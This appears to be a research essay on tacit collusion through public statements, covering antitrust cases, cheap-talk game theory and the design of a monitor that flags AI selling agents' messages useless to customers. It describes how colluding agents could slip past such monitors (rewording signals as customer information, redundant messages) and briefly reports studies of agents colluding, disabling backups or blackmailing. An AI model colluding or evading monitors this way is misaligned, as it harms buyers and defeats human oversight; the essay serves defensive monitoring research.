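Some companies also posted their wholesale prices at their offices or plants. They said this helped customers, and a Mobil official explained that a station owner could check that the company wasn't discriminating against him. The judges were not persuaded, because the companies already told station owners about price changes directly and could have reassured them in other ways. The postings were also unusually detailed, with separate prices and discounts for each zone, so competitors could see if anyone was quietly undercutting the new price.

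The history of the postings made them look worse. Until the late 1960s, staff at several companies checked prices with each other by telephone and in person. After the Supreme Court ruled against a similar exchange in 1969, Mobil dropped direct contact and began posting its prices at all its plants. One of its officials testified that the ruling had changed how the company communicated but that the company had not intended to change its business practices.

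The lack of benefit to customers helped the states because it suggested that the messages were meant for competitors and made an error by the court less harmful. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a company facing only indirect evidence can win before trial if its conduct has another plausible explanation and inferring a conspiracy would significantly deter useful behaviour. The judges accepted that a company might publish a price rise out of independent self-interest, but they saw little harm in deterring press releases that customers did not need.

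Even so, the press releases did not prove the case by themselves. The judges considered them together with the parallel prices, which they said would not have been enough alone either. They overturned a ruling that had ended the case before trial and held that a jury should decide whether the companies had colluded.

### Delta, AirTran and the first checked bag

In 2008 many American airlines had begun charging passengers for their first checked bag, but Delta and AirTran had not. Together they carried 92 percent of the traffic at Atlanta's airport, and each risked losing passengers to the other if it charged alone. Harrington gives this sequence of events.

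| Date in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Delta tells analysts that it is looking at a first-bag fee but has no plans for one yet |
| Before 23 October | Delta's staff put the chance that AirTran would match a fee at 50 percent, and their mid-range estimate is a loss of $46 million |
| 23 October | AirTran's chief executive, Robert Fornaro, answers a question about the fee on an earnings call |
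| After the call | A Delta executive raises the chance of a match to 90 percent, and the estimate becomes "slightly positive" |
| 27 October | Delta's leadership decides to introduce the fee |
| 5 November | Delta announces a fee of $15 from 5 December |
| 12 November | AirTran announces a fee of $15 from 5 December |

Fornaro had said that AirTran's systems were ready for a fee, but that the airline had held back mainly because its largest competitor in Atlanta didn't charge one. He said AirTran would "prefer to be a follower in a situation rather than a leader". When the analyst asked whether AirTran would consider a fee if Delta introduced one, Fornaro replied that it "would strongly consider it, yes".

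If only the probability changed in Delta's calculation, and the estimate moved in proportion to it, every ten percentage points were worth roughly $12 million. The fee would then have been profitable only at a probability of almost 90 percent, so a vaguer answer from Fornaro might not have been enough to justify it.

His answer would probably have passed the outside-benefit test. An analyst had asked about the fee, and anyone valuing AirTran's shares would have wanted to know whether it was coming. Even his remark about being a follower helped investors understand what this new revenue depended on.

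Passengers sued both airlines, and in 2010 the trial court refused to dismiss the case. The passengers only had to allege enough to raise a reasonable expectation that they would find evidence of an agreement, according to *U.S. Court Allows Challenge to Alleged Conspiracy Formed Through Public Statements*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day.

In 2017, after years of gathering evidence, they lost on summary judgment, meaning the judge ruled without a trial because no reasonable jury could find for them. Competition Policy International's *US Judge Clears Delta AirTran of Antitrust Violations* reports that they had also alleged coordination through industry conferences, joint negotiations with airport officials and an informal "grapevine". An appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2018.

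In Harrington's account, the trial judge thought the passengers had a plausible case but could not rule out that each airline had made its own decision. Testimony from the economist Dennis Carlton gave some support to that possibility. *Delta/AirTran Antitrust Case*, published by Compass Lexecon, the consultancy that worked for Delta, describes his testimony that industry conditions would have pushed Delta toward a fee in 2008 and that the airline had sound business reasons to introduce one.

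Harrington disagrees with the ruling and calls this "a compelling case" of coordination through public announcements. The passengers had a record of how much a competitor's statement changed a firm's calculation, which plaintiffs rarely get. Delta decided only four days after the call, and AirTran then chose the same fee and starting date. This is strong evidence that Fornaro's answer influenced Delta, but weaker evidence that he meant it to, since he was replying to a question.

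The American Antitrust Institute (2017), a non-profit that campaigns for competition enforcement, supported the passengers' appeal. By its account, the judge accepted that an invitation to collude can be evidence of a conspiracy and that a firm can issue one on an earnings call. But he considered it important that Fornaro had spoken in public and that his answer interested investors. He also worried that one company's public statement could "immobilize" another. If AirTran's answer made it illegal for Delta to introduce a fee, AirTran could block the fee just by talking about it.

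The institute replied that this concern applies to a firm that would have acted anyway, but the passengers claimed Delta would not have introduced the fee without AirTran's assurance. It quoted a standard legal treatise by Areeda and Hovenkamp, who agree that an unwanted invitation shouldn't stop an innocent firm from doing what it would have done anyway. But they add that any firm that accepts an invitation will be tempted to deny it. On this view, the passengers needed to show that the invitation caused the fee. Delta's revised estimate seems about as good as such evidence is likely to be, although the institute took no position on whether it was enough for a trial.

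### Would a stricter rule silence useful statements?

The American lawyer Donald Baker argues in *The Petroleum Products Litigation Adds to the Debate and Doubt* that a court will let many probable conspiracies escape if it demands too much evidence, but may punish harmless things a firm did on its own if it demands too little.

Judges have worried more about wrongly inferring collusion when the behaviour is valuable. In a 1986 case about price cuts, the Supreme Court warned that mistaken inferences of conspiracy can "chill the very conduct" that competition law is meant to protect. The same concern applies to statements that help a paper manufacturer plan its costs or an investor value an airline. A company that feared treble damages might stop giving notice of price rises, or answer every question about its plans with "no comment".

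Companies sometimes add that they have a duty to inform investors. This is a good defence for disclosures the law requires, but it covers little else. In the 2010 ruling, according to Jones Day, the judge noted that Delta and AirTran had not cited any securities regulation that covered their statements. The American Antitrust Institute also argues that companies don't have to give investors competitively sensitive information. Still, a rule against answers like Fornaro's would hurt investors, even if passengers gained more from it.

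A related complaint is that a vague rule leaves firms unsure what is allowed. In the Ethyl case, the judges noted that the agency had allowed thirty days' notice and announcements in the press but objected to a few more days' notice for customers. One judge on the panel agreed that the agency had failed to show enough harm but was less troubled by vagueness. He wrote that some vagueness is unavoidable in competition law, and that section 5 suits uncertain cases well because it leads only to orders about future conduct, not to criminal penalties or treble damages.

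None of these arguments gives much reason to excuse a message just because it is public. The oil companies had argued in their defence that their discounts were publicly available information. The Ninth Circuit called the argument circular, since the information was public only because the companies had published it. It agreed with the legal scholar Richard Posner that the legality of an exchange should not depend on whether its form is private or public. The American Antitrust Institute warned that excusing public invitations would give firms in concentrated industries an easy way to collude.

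A monitor of AI agents should likewise need more supporting evidence when a flag has more serious consequences. If a flag only prompts someone to read the thread, a lack of benefit to the customer may be reason enough. If it gets an agent suspended or its owner fined, the courts' demand for more evidence makes sense. For Ash's remark about holding at $90 next quarter, that evidence might be a log showing that Birch's agent had planned to cut its price to $80 and abandoned the plan after reading the remark.

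## When does a message that costs nothing and binds no one change what others do?

Birch's agent seems to have little reason to care about Ash's remark, "If others hold at $90 next quarter, so will we." Ash paid nothing to post it, can drop its price at any time and can't prove what it intends. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the term as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may still affect what a listener believes.

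Talk can matter even though it doesn't directly change what anyone earns, because people respond to it and their responses affect earnings. Whether they should respond depends on whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Suppose a company is deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally wants whichever job suits her, she will describe her ability truthfully and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays more, the company learns nothing from her claim that she can do it.

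### How much a biased seller can credibly say

Most sellers are somewhere between these two cases, since they want satisfied customers who also buy a little too much. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a sender can convey when its interests partly differ from the receiver's. They looked for equilibria, sets of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. In every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in.

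Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard example in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT. Applied to Ash's chairs, it assumes that their quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that Ash's agent knows the quality but the dentist doesn't. The dentist should buy more chairs if they are better, so her ideal order, measured on the same scale, equals the quality. The agent wants her to order 0.1 more than that, but not much more, because she would send chairs back. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the one it wanted.

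The agent won't keep reporting exact quality honestly. If the dentist took its figures at face value, it would add 0.1 to all of them, and if she subtracted 0.1 to correct for that, it would add 0.2. But the agent can credibly use two words, "basic" for quality below 0.3 and "good" for anything above. The dentist then orders the average for the interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the quality is exactly 0.3, the agent wants an order of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either word suits it equally. With worse chairs it prefers "basic", and with better ones "good". It could still exaggerate by calling a basic chair "good", but that would raise the order by 0.5, which is more than it wants.

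The cut-off of 0.3 comes from a general condition. If b is the sender's bias, three neighbouring cut-offs must satisfy

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With two intervals between 0 and 1, the cut-off is 1/2 − 2b. It follows that N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Three words require a bias below 1/12 and two require a bias below 1/4. With a larger bias than that, the agent can't credibly say anything. (In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired a flaw in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was correct.)

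The two words cut the dentist's expected squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031, or by 63 percent. The agent is better off too, because in this example its expected loss is always the dentist's plus a constant.

A monitor therefore shouldn't treat vagueness as a sign that a message is useless. "These chairs are good" is imprecise, costs nothing to say and binds no one, yet it may be the most that Ash can credibly tell a customer. Even a seller that cares only about making a sale can sometimes say something useful. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two products tells the buyer which is better. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But if Ash's agent would call its chairs the best in town whatever they were like, the dentist learns nothing from the claim. The outside-benefit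 test would flag this boast, although the boast doesn't help Birch either.

### Why the same words can have no effect

Every cheap-talk game also has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message. If the dentist ignores whatever the agent writes, the agent has no reason to choose its words with care. And if its words have nothing to do with the quality of the chairs, she is right to ignore them. This equilibrium exists even when the sender and the receiver want exactly the same thing.

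Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd to expect babbling when people share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. Listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message. Language models learned to write from people, so AI agents presumably start from the usual meanings too.

Words can also acquire meanings that an outsider wouldn't guess. Sally could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, and the company would understand her just as well if it knew the code. Harrington (2021), in *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy*, describes something similar among Norwegian petrol stations. From late 2017, at about eight in the morning, the chain Circle K would change the "valid from" date on its public list of recommended prices to that day. A competitor, YX, would do the same on its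 website between 8:30 and 9:30. At ten, both chains raised their pump prices to the recommended level, and others followed over the next few hours. In one example, the pump price rose from 14.70 to 15.90 kroner while the recommended price stayed at 15.90, so hardly anything on the website had changed except the date.

A driver who had worked out the pattern could have filled up before ten, but read literally, the page gave only a recommended price, which often wasn't what the stations charged. A monitor that judged the new date by its literal meaning would probably have flagged it, but would have flagged a pointless website update just as readily.

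### Two sellers and two stable prices

Ash's remark about next quarter is about what Ash will do, not about the quality of its chairs. Farrell and Rabin call a statement of this kind self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true, and self-committing if the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to carry it out. When Susan wants to have dinner with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her message is both, so he can safely believe her.

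Coordinating on prices can hurt buyers. Suppose Ash and Birch each choose a high-price or low-price policy for the next quarter, with these profits.

| | Birch prices high | Birch prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash prices high** | Ash 10, Birch 10 | Ash 3, Birch 7 |
| **Ash prices low** | Ash 7, Birch 3 | Ash 6, Birch 6 |

Buyers get a benefit of 2 if both sellers price high and 8 if both price low. A high-price policy here means something like "charge $90 for as long as the other seller does". A seller that undercuts its rival wins some extra customers at first, but then the rival reacts, so the seller gets only 7.

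A seller that changes its price alone would see its profit fall from 10 to 7 if both had been pricing high, and from 6 to 3 if both had been pricing low. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and which one the sellers end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose Birch thinks Ash will price high with probability p. A high price then earns Birch 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p, on average. A low price earns it 7p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + p. The two are equal when p is one half, so Birch should price high if it thinks Ash is more likely than not to do the same.

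Suppose both sellers now price low, and Birch thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Ash will price high. Birch would earn 5.1 on average by pricing high and 6.3 by pricing low, so it stays low. Then Ash's agent posts its remark, and Birch raises its estimate to 60 percent. Pricing high would now earn Birch 7.2 on average and pricing low 6.6, so it switches. If Ash expects this, it prices high as well. Each seller then gains 4 and the buyers lose 6, although the remark changed nobody's costs and committed nobody to anything. AirTran's earnings call changed Delta's expectations about the bag fee in the same way.

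(In this game the sellers together gain more than the buyers lose. In real markets it is usually the other way round, because some buyers go without when prices rise. Nothing in the argument depends on this.)

The remark works only because the sellers have two stable outcomes to choose between. Suppose a seller that undercut its rival could earn 12, perhaps because the rival wouldn't notice until the quarter was over. A low price would then earn 6 + 6p, which is more than 3 + 7p for every possible p. Each seller would price low whatever it expected the other to do, and no remark could change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Farrell and Rabin use to show where cheap talk should fail. They acknowledge that people cooperate in it more often than the payoffs would lead us to expect.

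Talk can also be unnecessary. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) give examples of markets where firms could reach collusive profits without communicating, and of others where they would need to communicate.

Sellers who both want to coordinate may still disagree about how. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one of them. Talking helped them avoid both entering, but it could not coordinate them fully if their interests conflicted even slightly. Two sellers who both want higher prices but disagree about whether to charge $90 or $100 have a similar problem. This may partly explain why the airlines in the fare-database case went back and forth for so long.

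### Why believe a seller that says it will price high?

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a serious objection to this account in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Suppose Ash plans to price low. It will earn 7 if Birch prices high and only 6 if Birch prices low, so it still wants Birch to expect a high price. Ash would therefore post the same remark whatever it planned to do. The remark is self-committing but not self-signalling, and in Aumann's view Birch should learn nothing from it.

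In Aumann's own example, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 8. Each would therefore like the other to hunt stag, even if she means to hunt rabbits herself.

Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to hunt the stag. They point out that a message about a plan can change the speaker's incentives as well as the listener's beliefs. If Ash is confident that Birch believes its message, Ash earns 10 by keeping its word and 7 by breaking it. Ash gains by lying only if it doubts that Birch will go along. Aumann's argument therefore shows that distrust can sustain itself, but it doesn't rule out self-sustaining trust.

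The amount of trust the sellers need also depends on the payoffs. Birch only has to think that Ash is as likely as not to price high. By the same calculation, a hunter should go after the stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that her partner will too. The objection is therefore much more worrying for the hunters than for the sellers.

Farrell and Rabin apply the objection directly to collusion. Two firms have been competing for some time, and one says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The message isn't self-signalling, because the speaker would profit from its rival's cut for at least one period even if it didn't intend to cut its own output. But Farrell and Rabin decline to conclude that such invitations are harmless, citing competition law, experiments and common sense.

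They also mention in a footnote that the objection doesn't apply if cheating is punished so harshly that the cheat ends up worse off than if nobody had tried to cooperate. The invitation then becomes self-signalling. In the chair market, suppose Birch would respond to a betrayal with a long price war, so that Ash would earn 5 by undercutting instead of 7. If Ash planned to price low, it would now prefer Birch to price low too, because it would then earn 6 instead of 5. It would therefore have no reason to say it planned to price high.

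This suggests that threats should make promises more believable. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) found that credible threats to punish cheating helped collusion most in a laboratory game, although promises also helped. Ash's remark contains a mild threat too, since Ash says it will hold its price "if others hold".

Honesty also matters, and Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. According to Wolitzky, theorists have found that in models like the one with the two words for quality, a very small chance of meeting an honest sender and a credulous receiver can rule out babbling, given some further assumptions. If this carries over to AI agents, training them not to lie could give customers more reason to believe what the agents write, but it could also have the unwanted effect of giving competitors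 more reason to believe it.

### One announcement heard by customers and rivals

Ash's agent writes to the dentist and Birch in the same thread. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies how a message's credibility changes when a second audience can hear it.

Suppose Ash has already decided whether to raise its price next quarter. Customers want to know so they can order early if the price will rise and wait if it won't. Birch wants to know because it wants to raise its own price if Ash does and leave it alone otherwise. The table gives invented figures for what Ash gains when each audience acts on the truth, compared with acting on the opposite belief.

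| Ash's actual plan | Gain from customers knowing | Gain from Birch knowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Keep the price | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Ash always gains when customers know the truth, because fewer of them cancel orders or complain. It also wants Birch to know when Ash plans to raise its price. But if Ash plans to keep its price, it would rather Birch wrongly expected a rise, set its own price too high and lost some sales.

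In a private message to Birch, Ash would therefore announce a rise whatever it planned to do, and Birch would ignore the message. In the shared thread, lying to Birch also means lying to customers. The total is positive in both rows, so Ash does best to tell the truth, and Birch can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. In their example, a firm wants to scare off a potential competitor but also needs to raise money from investors. If the investors matter more to the firm, the competitor can learn something from its public statements, even though it could not believe the same statements made privately.

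So an announcement can inform customers truthfully and still coordinate rivals. Birch believes this one only because customers rely on it, so the customer benefit that the outside-benefit test checks for also makes the signal to Birch more credible.

It can also answer Aumann's objection. In the game with the two pricing policies, a seller that means to price low gains only 1 (7 instead of 6) by persuading its rival to price high. If a false announcement would annoy customers and cost Ash more than 1 in lost business, Ash has no reason to announce a high price it doesn't intend to charge. Securities law may have made Valassis's offer to News America more credible in the same way.

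The second audience can also make a message less credible. If the −1 in the table were −4, meaning that Ash cared a lot about misleading Birch, the total in the second row would be −1 and nobody could believe a public announcement any longer. Customers would lose information that Ash would gladly have given them in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. A monitor might then flag a message as useless to customers when it is useless only because a competitor is in the thread.

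The third possibility is mutual discipline, in which neither audience could believe the sender in private but both can in public. Whatever its profits, a firm wants a high credit rating from bond raters and low wage demands from its union, so it is tempted to exaggerate its profits to the raters and understate them to the union. If both will hear the same claim, the firm may do best to tell the truth. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, confirmed in the laboratory that adding an audience changes communication between the sender and the original receiver.

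Airlines' earnings calls are a large real-world example of talk with two audiences, investors and rival airlines. In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) searched transcripts from eleven US airlines between 2002 and 2016 for statements about "capacity discipline", executives' term for limiting the number of seats on sale. When all the legacy airlines on a route (the older network carriers, such as American, Delta and United) had talked about it in the previous quarter, they offered about 2 percent fewer seats there, and fares tended to be higher.

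Aryal and colleagues found no reduction in seats when all but one of the legacy airlines on a route had talked about discipline, and none on routes where a legacy airline had a monopoly. If executives were only telling investors about cuts that each airline had decided on by itself, an airline that talked about discipline should have cut seats whether or not its competitors talked about it too. These findings are correlations, so they can't show what the executives intended, but they are hard to explain if investors were the only audience that mattered.

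A monitor that counted investors as the nominal audience might still have passed these statements. Harrington argues that investors learn something from an announcement about how competitors should behave only if it changes what the competitors do, so he treats the benefit to investors as a by-product. He would have the law treat such announcements as private messages from the firm to its rivals. The outside-benefit test could likewise ignore any benefit that would vanish if no competitor read the message. An early warning of a price rise would still pass, because a customer can order early whether or not Birch reads it.

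### Sales reports that nobody can check

The sellers needed to talk to agree on a high price, and they may also need to talk to find out whether the other is sticking to it. Each can follow the policy "charge $90 for as long as the other seller does" only if it can see what the other charges. If Ash lists its chairs at $90 but quietly gives discounts, Birch sees only that its own sales are down, which could just as well be due to weak demand.

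Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, studied a market of this kind, in which firms can't see their rivals' prices or sales. They identified conditions under which firms can collude almost perfectly if they talk, but always fall well short if they don't. The firms talk by reporting their own sales. Nobody can check these reports, so it isn't obvious why they should help.

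The messages help because sales move together when prices are equal. Suppose that when Ash and Birch both charge $90, their busy and quiet months coincide nine times out of ten. At the end of each month, they report "busy" or "quiet" at the same moment. If the reports match, they keep charging $90. If not, they start a price war.

A seller that has kept to $90 does best by reporting truthfully. If Ash had a busy month, Birch probably did too, so "busy" is the report most likely to match. But if Ash has been giving secret discounts, it can infer much less about Birch's sales from its own. Its best guess might then be right only six times out of ten, so it can lie but can't be sure which report will match Birch's.

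One month of secret discounts therefore raises the chance of a price war from 10 to 40 percent. The discounts aren't worth it if a price war would cost Ash more than about three and a third times what it gains from a month of them. The sellers have to report simultaneously, since otherwise the second could copy the first. The more closely their sales move together, the less often two sellers who have both kept to $90 will end up in a price war by accident.

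A report of this kind contains no price, plan or proposal, so a monitor that looked only for talk about prices would miss it. The outside-benefit test is more likely to catch it, because "We had a busy month" is of little use to someone buying chairs. But Ash's agent could get around the test by writing that a certain chair was its bestseller last month, which a buyer might want to know.

Unverifiable reports can also support legitimate cooperation. In a later paper, Awaya and Krishna mention organisations that use employees' assessments of one another to decide pay because they believe this makes people work harder. If Ash had several agents working on its listings, it might ask them to assess each other for the same reason. Those reports would be useful to Ash, so a monitor would have to count Ash as their audience.

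### What follows for the outside-benefit test

A message can coordinate sellers and also be useful to customers, as Ash's truthful announcement of a price rise is. A message that is useless to customers may coordinate nobody, because it is an empty boast, because the readers ignore it, or because the sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma where no remark would make a difference. Some messages that customers have no use for coordinate agents without harming anyone, as when two delivery agents agree which of them will use the loading bay first.

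A lack of outside benefit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for coordination, but it can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how much more common useless messages are among colluding agents than among others. If 60 percent of collusive messages and 20 percent of harmless ones were useless to customers, a flag would triple the monitor's estimate of the odds of collusion. If both figures were 40 percent, the estimate would stay the same.

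The theory suggests where the difference should be large. The sellers must have something to gain from talking, either because more than one price level is stable or because they can't see whether the others are cheating. A competitor must be able to read the message and have some reason to believe it, such as a threat of retaliation or the sender's record of keeping its word. If the sellers can collude without talking, there may be no collusive messages to find.

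The part of the message that helps competitors must also be separate from the part that helps customers. Ash can give the dentist a price and a delivery date without saying what it will do if others keep their price at $90, so its remark about that stands out. The test is much weaker when the same fact helps both, such as the date of a price rise, and weaker still when competitors believe the message because customers depend on it.

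Finally, harmless messages must usually have a use that the monitor can recognise. Whether they do depends partly on how the marketplace is set up. An extra sentence about next quarter is quite suspicious if sellers' agents fill in a form with a price, a quantity and a delivery date and rarely add anything else, but much less so in a thread where every agent chats about the weather.

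## How could a monitor measure whether a message benefits an outsider?

To measure what a message did for someone, a monitor has to compare the conversation that took place with one in which the sender wrote something else. Let m be the message, n a neutral message that could stand in its place, and b a person outside the conversation. The benefit of m to b is then

B(m, b) = E[b's outcome with m] − E[b's outcome with n],

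where E means the average over everything that might happen next. The monitor flags m if no outsider who counts gains more than a small threshold.

Suppose that without Ash's message about Thursday, the dentist has a 40 percent chance of choosing a seller who delivers too late, which would cost her $200. If the message removes that risk, it is worth $80 to her. "Thanks, noted" is worth nothing to her, because any other courtesy would have left her in the same position.

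Researchers who build teams of agents use similar formulas to decide which messages are worth sending. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) scores a message by how much it improves the receiver's best available decision compared with an empty message, so information that improves no decision scores zero. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) adds up the gains to all the sender's teammates. In its rescue task, a message claiming a survivor scores high if a teammate would otherwise have picked the same one. The outside-benefit test has the same form but counts gains to outsiders instead of teammates.

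The benefit can also be negative. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a message helps a receiver only if the gain exceeds the added burden, such as being distracted by irrelevant content. For example, forty lines of pleasantries might lead the dentist's agent to make a worse choice.

A benefit condition alone would still flag the thank-you. A monitor can avoid this by adding an influence condition, which requires that a flagged message also change what the receiving agent does. Suppose the monitor reruns Birch's pricing decision many times, and Birch prices high in 80 percent of the reruns with Ash's remark about next quarter and in 30 percent with a neutral message. A standard measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the possible outcomes. Here it is half of 0.5 + 0.5, or 0.5.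 For "Thanks, noted" it should be about zero, so the monitor would not flag it.

A monitor has to compare what happens after a message with what would have happened after a neutral one, not with what Birch did the day before. In the market with secret discounts, a truthful "We had a busy month" keeps the price at $90, so nothing visibly changes. If a neutral message had been sent instead, the reports wouldn't have matched and a price war would have begun.

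### Whose benefit counts

In the two-seller game from the previous section, Ash's remark moves both sellers from low prices to high ones. Each seller gains 4 and the buyers lose 6. If the sellers' owners count as outsiders, the remark has a benefit of 4 and passes. If only the buyers count, its benefit is −6 and the monitor flags it. Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't help, because the total is +2 and the remark would pass even though the buyers lose.

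Excluding the principals could fix this, since they are the ones who gain from a cartel, but the monitor would then flag harmless messages too. It would flag the delivery date, because the dentist is also a principal, and nearly everything Ash's own agents write to each other while doing useful work for Ash.

| Who counts | "If others hold at $90 next quarter, so will we" | "Pass mine and I'll pass yours" | "You write the listings, I'll check them" |
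|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone outside the conversation | Pass, because the sellers' owners gain | Flag | Pass |
| Anyone outside except principals | Flag | Flag | Flag, wrongly |
| Only the nominal audience | Flag | Flag | Pass |

Counting only benefits to the nominal audience classifies all three cases correctly. The nominal audience is the customer in the marketplace thread and Ash in the messages between Ash's own agents, so the same rule covers collusion against customers and principals. The broad rule in the top row also flags the second message, but only if nobody outside the conversation gains from it. If a contractor supplied both agents and Ash paid it for each approved listing, the contractor would gain and the message would pass.

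*Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies two agents that give verdicts on each other's work under a policy requiring each verdict to rest on the partner's complete raw log. An agreement to accept each other's work regardless of what the logs show does not benefit whoever wanted the logs checked.

When the nominal audience has many members, a message passes under the formula if it helps just one of them, even if it harms all the others. The container lines' announcements would have passed because they were of some use to customers who already knew their current rate. A monitor could instead use the average benefit across the audience, but then it might flag an answer that matters a great deal to the one customer who asked.

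### What to take out and what to put in its place

The simplest test is to delete the message and compare what happens with and without it. But if Birch's agent has just asked a question and gets no answer, it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to what Ash wrote. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives this warning about small neural networks, which may fail when an experimenter blanks out their messages even if the messages contained nothing useful. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) rejects deletion for language-model agents on similar grounds.

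Replacing a message with neutral text preserves the conversation's sequence of turns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced an AI assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. To check whether the shorter history explained the results, they also repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. The length of the filler hardly mattered. In 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

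A monitor that replaces a message with an artificial one may still miss some of the original's influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested sentences in a model's own reasoning, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from elsewhere barely changed how often it did so, while sentences newly generated by the same model at that point had much larger effects. If this carries over to messages between agents, a monitor that replaces messages with a stock phrase like "Acknowledged" would underestimate their influence and miss some collusion.

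The monitor could instead have Ash's agent write its message again from the same position. This gives natural text, but if the agent is determined to mention $90, every version will mention it and the monitor will find no difference. Mahale points out that redrawing a decision that always comes out the same gives a measured effect of exactly zero, however much the decision mattered. For the chair thread, the best replacement is probably an ordinary reply to the last question, without the suspicious sentence.

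The monitor also has to decide how much to replace at once. If Ash's agent mentions $90 three times, replacing one mention leaves two. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) measured this effect in artificial conversations containing messages that push an agent to break a rule, for example by disabling backups. Some conversations contained two such messages, either of which was enough to make the agent break the rule. The agent broke it 99 percent of the time with both messages in place, 81 percent after Chidichimo removed the more important one, and 7 percent after he removed the group his method had selected. With three interchangeable messages, the agent still broke the rule 99 percent of the time after the single removal, but only 10 percent after the group removal.

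This redundancy also appeared outside the artificial set-up. In a simulated software task where the agents wrote their own messages, Chidichimo's method classed 61 percent of the violations it could analyse as redundant. A monitor that tests messages one at a time would often rate all of them as unimportant.

Testing the whole thread at once has the opposite fault, since the thread would pass because of the delivery date, despite the remark about next quarter. Ideally the monitor would look for any group of sentences that together influence Birch and don't help the dentist, but ten sentences form 1,023 possible groups, and fifty form more than a quadrillion. Chidichimo's method shortlists at most eight messages and tries every combination of those, so a conversation of N messages takes at most 6N + 258 evaluations of the model, or 558 for fifty messages.

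Sometimes messages have an effect only in combination. In *Sticky Collusion*, an offer to accept the partner's work counts as an agreement only if the partner responds in kind. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility in such cases using Shapley values, which average how much each step adds across all possible combinations of the other steps. In a test where a failure required two bad steps together, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total of about 0.91.

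### Expected, realised and delayed benefit

Suppose Ash warns a customer that chairs may soon cost more, she orders early, and the price doesn't rise. She gained nothing, but the warning was useful when Ash sent it, so the formula uses expected benefit. The influence condition should also use expected influence, because otherwise an invitation to collude would count only if the rival accepted it. An invitation with a one-in-five chance of changing Birch's price would then score 0.2 whether or not Birch accepts.

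Estimating an expected effect from a single recorded conversation can mislead, as Mahale shows with a chain of four steps. The decisive step is a coin toss that comes up 0 or 1. The last step copies that result 90 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the final score is the average of these two steps' results. The other two steps, including the first in the chain, are coin tosses that affect nothing.

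In the recorded run, the score was 1. If we toss the irrelevant first coin again and rerun everything after it, the score averages 0.5. If we toss the decisive coin again, the score also averages 0.5. Both steps therefore seem to have the same effect, although the first coin has no effect on the score.

Comparing the edited runs with fresh, unedited runs instead of an old run corrects the mistake. The irrelevant coin then has an effect of zero and the decisive one an effect of 0.45. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this kind of control, which it calls a paired placebo, to test whether one AI model can find and correct another's mistake. It reruns the conversation with the original action in place and subtracts the rate at which the agent succeeds anyway.

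A monitor could also keep the random factors fixed and work out what would have happened in the same run if a step had been different. Mahale shows that, measured this way, the decisive step has an effect of exactly zero about one time in ten, because its direct effect on the score and its effect through the last step cancel out.

A message's harms can cancel its benefits in the same way. Suppose Ash announces that its price will rise next month. Customers gain 3 by ordering early, but Birch reads the announcement and raises its own price, which costs them 5. The formula gives −2, so the monitor flags the announcement. If the monitor reruns the market with the announcement hidden from Birch, the benefit is 3 and the announcement passes.

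Customers should care about the total of −2, and using it would catch some messages with two audiences. But the monitor would have to predict how the whole market responds. The 3 is easier to estimate because it depends only on what a customer does with the news, and it is closer to what people usually mean by a useful message. A monitor that uses the 3 would let through some useful messages that also raise prices.

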